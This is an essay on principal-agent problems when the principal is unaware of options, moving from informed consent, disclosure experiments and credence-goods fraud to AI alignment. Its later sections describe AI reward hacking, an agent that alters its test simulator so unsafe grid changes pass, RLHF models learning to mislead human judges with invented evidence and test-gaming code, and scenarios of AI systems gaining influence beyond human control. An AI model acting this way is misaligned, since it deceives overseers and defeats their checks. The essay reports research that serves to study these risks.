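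The court's own test is whether the risk would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, or whether the doctor should realise that it would matter to this particular patient. The test replaces the doctor's standard with the patient's, but the doctor still has to apply it. The judges could review McLellan's decision because other obstetricians knew about shoulder dystocia and could testify about it. If nobody but the agent had the relevant concept, nobody could review his answer in this way. An agent who benefits from the principal's ignorance could then leave out what matters, as the broker could when his client demands "all material risks".

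The question also has too many true answers. Lord Eassie, one of the Scottish judges, objected that general concerns set no clear limits to the reply and that too much information may confuse or alarm a patient. If an agent knows 1,000 possibly relevant facts that the principal has never thought of, listing them at a minute each would take him more than 16 hours. Even this might not be enough, because some facts matter only in combination. In Li and Schipper's experiment, version a is good for the buyer if the quality is 3 and bad if it is 2. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs, which would take nearly a year to list at the same rate. The agent therefore has to select, so what the principal hears depends on his judgement of what matters to her.

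She may also fail to understand the answer. Li and Schipper compared buyers who knew about both attributes from the start with buyers who at first knew only about quality. In theory, sellers should not mention the feature when doing so would reduce their sales. Some mentioned it anyway, which confused the buyers. This confusion was the main reason the full truth came out less often in the second group, even though the product had only four possible cases. The Supreme Court likewise warned doctors against "bombarding" patients with technical information they cannot be expected to grasp. If the missing concept is far from anything the principal knows, she may need to be taught it before the answer is useful to her.

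The question can still help a lot if the agent means well. He may have kept quiet only because he assumed that the principal already knew or preferred not to hear. Patients, for example, are entitled to refuse information about risks. Asking makes clear that the principal wants the information.

Often he only has to mention the subject. Jing Li's *Information Structures with Unawareness* (2008) retells a Sherlock Holmes story in which Watson knows that the dog in the stable did not bark, but never considers whether there was an intruder. If someone asked him, he would realize at once that there was none, because the dog would have barked. He would need no new evidence. Likewise, hearing that the product comes in two versions turns a buyer's conceptual gap into an informational one, so she can ask which version it is and avoid losing 6.

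The principal can also ask a narrower question, such as "Is there anything that would make me decide differently?" This shortens the list and gives the agent less room to apply his own idea of what matters. McLellan testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean if she had heard about shoulder dystocia. An honest answer would therefore have had to include that risk, even if McLellan thought it too small to discuss. The narrower question works only if the agent can predict how the principal would react, which is harder when he does not know her well.

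Organisations that buy complex projects sometimes put the general question to many firms at once through a request for information. Pram and Schipper's *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025) builds a formal auction partly on this practice. In its example, one firm has thought of cost items a and b and bids 64, while another has thought of b and c and bids 67, so neither bid covers the whole project. A mediator announces all three items, and the firms have to revise their bids. The first firm might add 16 for item c, raising its bid to 80. This repeats until nobody has anything to add, and the payments make honest reporting each firm's best strategy. The buyer does not have to know about any of the items beforehand, but an item that no firm has thought of will still be missing at the end.

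## Will the agent tell the principal what she has missed?

An agent might volunteer what the principal does not know to ask about. Economists have a well-known argument, called unravelling, that he will disclose everything he can prove, even when it counts against him. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces the argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

### Why silence normally gives the seller away

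The product in Li and Schipper's experiment shows how unravelling works. As before, a fully informed buyer would take one unit if the product has quality 2 and version a, two if it has quality 2 and version b, three if it has quality 3 and version b, and four if it has quality 3 and version a. The seller, who earns $4 per unit, may be silent or vague, but he cannot lie. Suppose for now that the buyer knows that both attributes exist and considers the four combinations equally likely.

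1. If silence told her nothing, she would buy two units, which give her the best average payoff, 11.75. A seller whose product would sell three or four units therefore proves what he has.
2. The buyer can work this out, so she takes silence to mean quality 2. One unit and two units then give her the same average payoff, 12. A seller with version b cannot be sure that she will take two, so he proves that he has version b.
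3. Only a seller with quality 2 and version a still has a reason to keep quiet. The buyer knows this too, and she buys one unit.

The argument works without the seller's goodwill, but only if he can prove his claims cheaply, the buyer knows he has the information, and she treats silence with suspicion. It also assumes that at least one silent seller would always gain by setting himself apart from the others. According to *From Design to Disclosure*, this assumption fails in many settings.

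Real people are often not suspicious enough of silence. In an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it or withhold it from a second player, who had to guess it. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. In 45 rounds with 324 participants, about 95% of the senders with a 4 or 5 showed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding it earned them more because the guessers overestimated hidden numbers.

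Taking turns as sender did not make players noticeably more suspicious as guessers. When they also learned the true number after every round, their behaviour eventually matched the theory. Late in the session, some groups received general statistics on how often senders disclosed each number, but these were not enough to correct the mistake.

### Silence about something she has never thought of

A buyer who has never thought of the feature cannot treat silence about it as a bad sign. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows that unravelling can then fail, however carefully she reasons. Suppose the product has quality 2 and version a, and she has never thought about versions. Unravelling still works for quality, so she learns that it is 2. She then buys two units instead of one, expecting a payoff of 16 but getting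 8, and the seller earns $8 instead of $4.

Whether he mentions the feature depends on which product he has:

| Product | Seller's income if he keeps quiet about the feature | Seller's income if he reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 2, version a | $8 | $4 |
| Quality 2, version b | $8 | $8 |
| Quality 3, version b | $12 | $12 |
| Quality 3, version a | $12 | $16 |

The seller gains by revealing version a when the quality is 3, and loses by revealing it when the quality is 2. In the second case he has to avoid the subject altogether, because even a vague remark would hurt him. If he said only that the product comes in two versions, the buyer could wonder why he did not say which one he had, and unravelling would start again.

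*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) reaches a similar result for product ratings. It assumes that a buyer who has never heard of a rating does not change her beliefs when she sees none. Sellers whose rating would reveal below-average quality then prefer not to tell her about it.

### What sellers and buyers did in the laboratory

Li and Schipper tested the theory on 804 participants at universities in California and Xi'an, China. For the first 15 rounds, the product's only attribute was its quality. The feature was added in round 16. In half of the sessions, both players learned about it before the seller chose his message. In the other half, only the seller did, and the buyer found out only if the seller mentioned it.

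When the product had quality 2 and version a, the full truth came out and the buyer acted on it in 53% of cases if she knew about the feature from the start, and in 27% if she did not. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but it also predicts that no seller in these cases would mention the feature to an unaware buyer, and 46 of 66 (70%) did. With an aware buyer, 79% of sellers mentioned it, and the difference between 70% and 79% could easily be due to chance.

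Most buyers who were told about the feature then failed to use the information. Of all the buyers who started out unaware, only 29% bought one unit, the best quantity. Some of the others could not have known to do so, because their sellers never mentioned the feature. But even among the 46 buyers whose sellers did mention it, only 18 bought one unit.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that people struggle to use a new concept at short notice than that sellers hide one. The sellers may not have noticed that they had something to hide. Interviews after the first Chinese sessions revealed that they had overlooked the line explaining that the buyer did not know about the feature. Li and Schipper made the instructions clearer for the later sessions, and the share of sellers who mentioned the feature to unaware buyers fell from 11 of 13 to 20 of 32. These numbers are small, but they suggest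 that sellers hide more when they understand their advantage. A far more intelligent agent would be less likely to overlook that advantage.

Practice cannot help buyers here the way it helped the guessers, because a buyer who has heard of the feature can no longer play the game unaware of it.

### Showing the extremes and hiding the middle

An agent can sometimes gain most by telling the principal about some options and not others. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who draws up a delegation set without knowing all the options, such as an executive who gives a procurement manager a list of approved products. She can permit only options she can name, but the agent may tell her about more before she writes the list.

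Suppose the same manager, who always wants 10 more than is right, is choosing the size of a machine instead of a budget, with the same numbers. An owner who knew of every machine would again set the ceiling at 90, for an average loss of about 87.

Now suppose she has never heard of any machine with a size near 90. The manager does best to tell her about every machine except those between about 82 and 98. She would like to cap the size at 90, but she must either cap it at 82 or also allow 98. If she allows 98, he will pick it over 82 whenever the right size is above 80. In those cases the right size is 90 on average, so 82 and 98 are equally far from that average. If he instead shows her a machine slightly smaller than 98, she strictly prefers to allow it.

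The manager gives up some machines he would occasionally have liked, and in return gets a large one that a fully aware owner would have forbidden. His average loss, the squared distance from the size he wants, falls from about 27 to 9. Hers rises from 87 to about 95; it would have been 100 if she had let him choose freely. So he has undone most of the benefit of her ceiling, although everything he told her was true. To do this he has to predict how she will respond to each possible selection, and the better he reasons, the easier this is.

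She does not need to know much to protect herself. If she already knows of a machine of size 90, the manager has no reason to hide anything. If the closest one she knows of is size 86, he can hide only the machines between 86 and 94.

The manager's method works only if the principal has to name each machine she permits. If she were merely uncertain which machines existed, she could permit "any machine up to size 90" and close the gap. But a general description might also permit a machine with a harmful property she has never considered. Auster and Pavoni point out that whether such a description helps her depends on details she is unaware of.

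For the same reason, it matters whether she lists what she permits or what she forbids. If she knows every option, the two lists have the same effect. If she does not, a list of forbidden machines leaves the manager free to buy anything she has not thought of, and he has no reason to tell her about it. A list of permitted machines at least gives him a reason to tell her about any others he wants.

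She could also add a clause that lets him propose further machines once he knows what size is right. For a given list this helps her, because he can ask for a machine in the gap when he needs one. But he will tell her less at the start if he knows he can ask later. Suppose the machine closest to 90 that she already knows has size 80. He hides everything between 80 and 100, gets 100 onto the list, and later obtains whatever he wants in between. Her average loss is about 93, slightly below the 95 she would have without the clause. If the closest machine she knows has size 75, he can eventually get anything up to 105, and her loss is about 98. In this example, the clause benefits her only if she already knows of a machine within about 12 of the ideal ceiling.

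The owner accepts some proposals that she should reject, because she cannot imagine the other machines the agent might have proposed in other circumstances. She infers only that he prefers the proposed machine to everything on her list. If she were fully aware, she could infer the right size from his proposal and would insist on a smaller machine than the one he asked for.

Auster and Pavoni also collected reports from about 1,400 retail investors in Italy for a companion paper. Investors who knew less about finance reported choosing from fewer products, and they perceived those products as more extreme. This fits the model, but the data are self-reported and have other possible explanations. Novices may remember fewer products or find ordinary ones extreme, and advisers may offer them fewer products to avoid confusing them.

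### Costs she has not thought of

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a principal who is unaware of some of the costs the agent might have. The principal might be a government that orders a new weapon system without knowing everything that affects the contractor's costs. Before she makes an offer, the agent can tell her that other cost levels are possible, without saying which is his. She then offers a menu of quantities and prices, much as the monopoly did in Arrow's example.

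Suppose each unit costs the contractor $1, $2 or $3, and q units are worth 50q − q²/4 dollars to the principal, a formula from one of the paper's examples. If she has thought only of costs of $1 and $2 and considers them equally likely, her best menu is 98 units for $192 or 94 units for $188. A contractor with a cost of $3 would lose money on either, so he has nothing to lose by telling her that costs can be that high. If she then considers all three levels equally likely, her menu changes:

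| Contractor's cost per unit | Offer before she hears of $3 costs | Offer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 98 units for $192 | 98 units for $282 |
| $2 | 94 units for $188 | 94 units for $278 |
| $3 | None he would accept | 90 units for $270 |

Contractors with lower costs do the same work as before and receive $90 more, so they also want her to hear about the higher cost, which makes them look better by comparison. This is not always true with more than three cost levels. The principal may conclude that only high-cost contractors would have spoken up, and so design the menu for them, which can leave a low-cost contractor slightly worse off.

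Suppose instead that she has thought of costs of $2 and $3, but not of $1. Her menu is 92 units for $276 or 96 units for $284. A contractor with a cost of $1 takes the larger order and makes a profit of $188. If he told her that a cost of $1 was possible, she would conclude that it was his own cost, because contractors with higher costs can only lose by mentioning it. She would then offer him 98 units for $98, which would leave him no profit, so no contractor tells her.

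How much she loses from this silence depends on how common low-cost contractors are. If the three cost levels are equally likely, she loses almost nothing, since a principal who knew all three would still pay a contractor with a cost of $1 about $282. If nine contractors in ten had a cost of $1, she could offer each of them $214 for 98 units instead of $284 for 96.

Francetich and Schipper sum up their results as "Bad news are sometimes shared, good news are always withheld." In Li and Schipper's theory, the seller does the opposite, revealing a useful feature and hiding a harmful one. In both cases, the agent speaks when doing so will lead the principal to pay him more. She therefore cannot rely on a simple rule such as assuming that silence hides bad news.

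### Which omissions last

An omission tends to correct itself if it costs the agent money. If it benefits him, the principal may still discover it from her results, although by then she has usually paid for it. The examples differ in this respect:

| What she has not thought of | Does the agent gain by telling her? | Would her results reveal a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that makes the product more useful | Yes | Yes, she would get 14 when she expected 18 |
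| A feature that makes the product less useful | No | Yes, she gets 8 when she expected 16 |
| Higher costs | Yes | Yes, some contractors would refuse every offer |
| Lower costs | No | No, she gets the units she ordered at the price she offered |
| Machines of medium size | No | No, the machine is one that she approved |

The last two omissions can continue indefinitely, because the agent has no reason to speak and nothing surprises the principal. Piermont's investor, who had never thought of exchange rates, was in the same position, since she could attribute her varying returns to luck.

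Unawareness can also last when nobody profits from it. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) points out that no player may have an incentive to mention an action, for example because it is always worse than some alternative. A player's own choices can also keep him from finding out what he has missed. In one of the paper's examples, a player never learns of his opponent's move because he would discover it only by making a choice that looks worse to him than his usual one. A principal who always does what seems best to her can stay unaware in the same way, unless a rival of the agent speaks up or she finds a way to reward disclosure.

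When the agent tells her something new, she has reason to suspect there is more. Francetich and Schipper acknowledge this, but in their model she can do nothing about it, because she cannot name what he may have left out. They add that officials face a similar difficulty in practice, since legislators rarely like to grant money for something unspecified.

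## How much can the principal lose?

The losses in these examples are modest. When the manager hid some of the machines, for instance, the owner's average loss rose only from 87 to about 95. How much larger the losses can get depends on what the principal left out of the contract and how far the agent can push what she included.

### Contracts that leave things out

A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people can hardly ever write one. Their example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't want the farmer to owe peas after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten ones, but the agreement has no exception for either case. Contracts have such gaps because people cannot think of everything, because extra terms cost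 money to draft and enforce, and because courts cannot check some of the facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate once they know more.

Designers of AI systems have the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which scores what the system does, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle a group of targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such mistakes in the reward function "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract for a language model would have to specify the right reward for every possible output to every possible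 input, and there are far too many to list.

Custom and law fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in his path. The contract does not mention vases, but he walks around the vase because he knows that people would blame him for breaking it. A robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to predict what a community would object to, and to count those objections as reasons against acting. This would protect the vase, but it would help less with an action that nobody has considered, because there may be no custom or court ruling that covers it.

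### When trying harder makes things worse

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study when an incomplete reward harms the principal. In their model, the principal cares about several attributes of the world but can reward the agent for only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so more of one eventually means less of another. The agent keeps changing the world in whatever way raises its reward.

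For example, suppose the principal divides 10 units of resources between x and y, and the result is worth √x + √y to her. She rewards the agent only for x, which starts at 1.

| x | y | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The principal gains at first because she had too little x. An agent that stopped halfway would give her the best possible result. An agent better at raising x continues until no y is left, and she ends up worse off than when she started. She gets no early warning, because her welfare rises with the reward until x reaches 5.

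Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, the total is 16. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. But if the designers reward only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, so the total falls to 14.1. Rewarding any other pair would lead to the same total.

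These losses are limited because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses can grow without limit if trading one attribute for another becomes worse and worse for the principal, and if an attribute she has left out can fall far enough. Formally, the first condition is that, for any value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad.

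Suppose y can fall below zero, as savings can turn into debt, and each unit below zero reduces the value to the principal by 1. An agent that raises x to 100 leaves y at −90, and the result is worth 10 − 90 = −80 to her. If it raises x to 10,000, y falls to −9,990 and the result is worth 100 − 9,990 = −9,890. If the value were x + y instead, she would always have 10 and would lose nothing by leaving y out.

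The same paper describes two ways to avoid the loss. In the first, the agent keeps every omitted attribute as it was, so any gain in its reward is also a gain for the principal. In the second, the principal keeps revising the reward to target the attributes that matter most to her at that point. The second way works if the agent does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than she can react. In the example, she would reward x until it reached 5 and then stop the agent.

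However, both remedies require someone to know what the principal has left out. In this model, she cannot tell the agent about everything she values, but she can see how all of it is doing. If she had never thought of y, she would see no reason to stop at 5. And an agent can hold the omitted attributes steady only if it knows what they are or changes almost nothing.

### What experts take when nobody can check

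Economists have measured some losses of this kind in markets for credence goods, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) gives the example of a car mechanic, who may replace parts that were fine, do too little to fix the fault, or charge for work he has not done. Often the customer cannot tell even afterwards whether he did any of these. If she can neither check what he did nor hold him liable for the result, standard theory predicts that he will always do the smallest repair and charge for the most expensive one.

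Taxi rides are a good place to test this, because a detour can hardly be an honest misdiagnosis. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) sent undercover passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Passengers worked in groups of three, taking separate taxis between the same two points a minute or two apart, while hidden GPS devices recorded each route. The first passenger named only the destination, in Greek. The second added, in Greek, that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he did not know the Greek fare system either.

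In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), taxi drivers' detours were about twice as long for passengers who did not know the city as for locals. But the detours were short, about 5% of the distance overall, and cost passengers less than €1 on average. Drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers and 6% of the Greek speakers, typically by about €3, or a quarter of the fare. A foreigner could therefore expect to lose less than €1.70 on a fare of about €12. Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that drivers charged 77% of foreigners correctly, although the drivers kept all the money and had no reason to expect to see these passengers again.

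The losses were larger in a computer repair experiment, *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016). Undercover customers took computers with the same fault, a bad memory module, to 61 Austrian repair shops. Half mentioned that they had insurance. The University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers* reports that this raised the price by 80%, mainly because the shops replaced parts unnecessarily and billed for too many hours. Incompetence does not seem to explain the difference. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) notes that a few shops recommended replacing the whole computer, but about equally often in both groups. The insured customers knew as much about computers as the others, but they had less reason to question the bill, and the shops took advantage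 of that.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. According to The Journalist's Resource, he had a recent X-ray and one superficial cavity. Under Swiss guidelines, such a cavity needs only regular brushing and another check after a year. But 28% of the dentists recommended unnecessary treatment. Some may honestly have disagreed with the guidelines, but money probably played a part, because a 2017 version of the paper found that dentists with more free appointments recommended more unnecessary treatment.

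Customers who know more seem to fare better. An earlier version of the taxi paper (2011) cites a Swiss study of seven major operations. Ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of them than doctors and their families were.

These losses are real but far from ruinous, and the experts behaved better than the theory predicts. This is only limited comfort for a principal who faces a far more intelligent agent. Many of the taxi drivers, at least, were honest when nothing forced them to be, and an agent without such scruples might act more as the theory predicts. The economists could also measure the fraud only because they had another way to know the right answer: a GPS record, a fault they had planted themselves, or a guideline. They couldn't run such a study where only the agent knows what the principal needs.

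### Would a cleverer agent take more?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that people could gradually lose control of the future to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. Such a system can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because it can observe whether they do, but it can't learn in the same way how to help them decide whether the candidate would create the kind of society they want. As AI improves, companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers, and investors who hoped to do good would get advice that only made them feel they had done so. Some AI systems would also seek influence for themselves, and people might eventually be unable to take it back.

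Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that nothing in the large literature on principal-agent problems supports this fear. He expects rents and other losses to grow roughly in proportion to what is at stake. If the manager in the first worked example ran a project ten times as large, his rent would be 100 instead of 10, but the owner would keep 600 instead of 60. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who coordinate with one another, but they have not found that cleverer agents are worse. Their models usually assume an agent who already reasons perfectly. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers to run the kingdom, and suspects the child would do better with more capable ones.

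A weak point in this argument is that the principal in the usual models also reasons perfectly, so a clever agent cannot surprise her. Hanson said that models with a limited principal and a fully rational agent also existed, and that they did not show huge extra rents either. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, found this surprising and asked which models he meant. Hanson pointed to general searches of the literature and three papers. Wei Dai replied that in all three, either the agent was the limited party or both were equally limited, and that he had found no paper of the kind Hanson described.

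In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched at length and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They suggest that economists have had little reason to write more because they usually study sophisticated firms dealing with less sophisticated consumers or workers, and their models treat the firm as the principal. Carlier and Davidson also warn that results depend heavily on the details of each model. Because economists have hardly studied cleverer agents, their failure to find ruinous losses is weak evidence that such losses cannot occur.

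#### Ordinary rents that accumulate

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not require unusually high rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents for a long time and use them to gain wealth and influence. People might become richer and still lose, because they also care about their share of influence over the future.

Suppose, for example, that total wealth grows by 5% a year, and each year AI systems gain 2% of whatever people still own. After 50 years, people would be about four times as rich as at the start, but they would own only 36% of the total. No single year would look like a disaster. What the AI systems then did with their 64% would not count as an agency rent, just as an employee's pay is a cost of employing him but a crime he commits with the money is not.

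It is uncertain whether AI systems could accumulate wealth in this way. Hanson accepts that they might if they were allowed to keep what they earned, but notes that the gains could go to their owners instead, as most of what slaves produced went to slave owners. Carlier and Davidson add that AI systems are easy to copy, so competition among them might keep rents low, and that a system switched off after each task has little chance to save. But rents tend to rise when tasks become more complex and harder to monitor. So although Christiano's reply removes the conflict with the economic literature, it does not show that his scenario is likely.

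#### Agents who ignore the contract

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, objected that Hanson's argument depends on someone enforcing the rules. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, he points out that several child rulers did lose everything to their advisers. Richard III, the official protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions that punish them if they go too far. In politics, where the agent may be able to seize those institutions, betrayals have been much worse.

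A list of deposed child rulers is weak evidence of how common such betrayals are. One reader suggested it would be better to check whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. If they do not, a wider gap in ability may not make delegation more dangerous. Nobody in the exchange had the figures to make this comparison.

Armstrong's objection matters most if AI systems become too powerful for courts and governments to restrain. Carlier and Davidson think enforcement is more plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They also expect that people would stop using AI if they could not enforce the terms of its use. That may be too optimistic, because people could discover the problem only after they depend on AI, and an agent that intends to break the rules has good reason to follow them until then.

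#### Harm that nobody foresaw

The most severe losses in this debate come from a single action the principal never considered. Carlier and Davidson cite computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of people asking a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine invents a catalyst that does this quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, oxygen would be an attribute that the principal left out and that can fall far enough to ruin her.

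Carlier and Davidson doubt that economists could learn much about such accidents from agency models, even if they built unawareness into them. In one model they found, an employer does not know that her worker can improve his short-term results at the expense of her future profits. The worker does so and gains, and she loses. Her loss follows almost directly from the assumption that he has a harmful option she does not know about. The disagreement is over whether people will overlook such options. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for example, thinks designers can easily rule out harmful actions by adding simple terms to the objective. A model cannot show whether he would have thought of all the terms he needed.

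Hanson disagreed, arguing that real principals are often unaware of things and that agency theory is supposed to describe real principals. If leaving out unawareness had made the theory fail badly, economists would have had good reason to add it. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is different must claim either that it involves unawareness of a very different kind or scale, or that models of unawareness would teach economists something new. He thought people who make the second claim have "a mild burden of proof" to produce such models. He also argued that a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions, as they do in supply and demand.

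Carlier and Davidson conceded that an accident like Russell's would require unawareness on a far larger scale than people normally experience, and that this counts against the scenario. But they thought a sudden and very large gap in intelligence could plausibly produce such unawareness. Hanson is right that someone who predicts ruin should give an argument for it. He should also argue that future agents will resemble past ones in the ways that kept losses modest, because the record of modest losses is reassuring only if they do.

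### What newer models add

Economists and computer scientists have since published more of the models that Hanson asked for. Nobody could have predicted from the assumption of unawareness alone which options Auster and Pavoni's agent would hide, or which costs Francetich and Schipper's contractor would mention. Piermont studies rules that could lead a better-informed agent to reveal what the principal cannot express. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also does more than restate its premises, because it distinguishes cases where an omission is harmless from cases where it is ruinous.

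Carlier and Davidson's complaint applies more to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026). In its model, an AI agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent partly shares the principal's aims and partly pursues its score. Wang and Huang prove that the agent neglects the qualities that nobody evaluates, which is close to what they assume. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached the same conclusion about human workers in 1991.

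The model is still useful for estimating the size of the loss. Suppose again that the principal values √x + √y and the agent has 10 units of effort to divide between x and y, but the evaluation counts only √x. If the agent gives equal weight to her aims and to its score, it puts 8 units into x and 2 into y. She gets 4.24, only 5% less than the best possible 4.47. If it gives 90% of the weight to its score, she gets 3.46. In this example, an agent that gives even half the weight to her aims does much of what she forgot to ask for.

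Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as AI agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs checking. If every pair does, 10 tools produce at least 55 things to evaluate and 100 tools produce 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the 55 but only 10% of the 5,050. The principal's losses may grow more slowly, since many of the unchecked interactions may hardly matter. In this part of the model, the agent can neglect a quality but not actively damage it, so the loss has a limit.

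Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that much larger losses are likely. They consider an agent that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes, such as keeping the number of power cuts low. Most power cuts happen because safety systems shut down part of the grid when a sensor reading is too high. A capable agent could reduce the count by raising the limits that trigger a shutdown and altering the simulator that tests its work so that the tests still pass. These changes would make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An incompetent agent would be safer because it would not get its changes accepted.

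The designer could forbid this particular trick once she knew about it, but there may be too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much she would have to tell the agent about her preferences to make it safe. In their simplest case, a fraction s of all outcomes is safe, and the agent can bring about any given outcome only with probability p, depending on circumstances she does not know in advance. She wants the result to be safe with probability v. The information she must supply, in bits, is at least

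(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))].

The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The principal multiplies it by 1/p because a safe outcome is useless if the agent cannot reach it, so she needs alternatives for many circumstances.

If one outcome in a million is safe, p is one in a billion and v is one half, the minimum is about 9 billion bits, or just over a gigabyte. That is small compared with the data developers use to train AI systems. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

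The main theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about other outcomes from learning whether one is good. In reality, an agent that knows people dislike one kind of blackout can infer that they dislike similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that this may not reduce the requirement much, but leave a fuller treatment to later work.

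An even more important assumption is that pursuing a goal unrelated to the principal's would be far worse for her than random behaviour. They give the example of a humanoid robot, which would fall over and lie there if it moved at random. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world until people could no longer live in it. The assumption is plausible for an agent with enough power over the world, but the theorem does not prove it.

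They also prove that however little the designer can tell an agent, there is some combination of goal and restraint with which it does better than random behaviour. The agent that stops when x reaches 5 is an example. But the theorem does not specify where the agent should stop, and a principal who has never thought of y cannot work it out from x.

These models are only a partial answer to Carlier and Davidson. They show that unawareness can have surprising effects, and that it leads to large losses when the agent cares little about what the principal left out, has the power to damage it, and keeps going after the damage begins. But in each model, the modeller decides what the principal has overlooked. The models therefore can't be used to estimate how much real people would overlook when dealing with an agent far more intelligent than themselves, and their losses depend mainly on that.

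## How well do people judge AI work that is beyond them?

A principal who pays for results, or who trains an AI system on her approval, has to recognise a good result. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system whether a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. She may approve a calculation that contains an error, or reject a correct one because it conflicts with her mistaken estimate. She may also accept a correct calculation of the load when the main danger to the bridge is wind.

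Researchers have measured fairly directly how often people approve incorrect work. Evidence about the rejection of correct work is newer and comes mostly from faulty answer keys and automatic graders. Hardly anyone has measured how often people accept a correct answer to the wrong question.

### Approving wrong work

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a "reward model" to predict those judgements, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

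Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could run the programs on their own tests. The judges didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and one based on general comparisons of chatbots.

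| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people approved, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers barely improved. After the task-specific training, people judged the reading answers less accurately than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after, so they had not become careless. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

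The programming task shows how training produced this result. In a pilot study, people checked a program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write tangled programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. In one comparison, the later model's program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. On the reading task, the model learned to invent more plausible evidence and to stop contradicting itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

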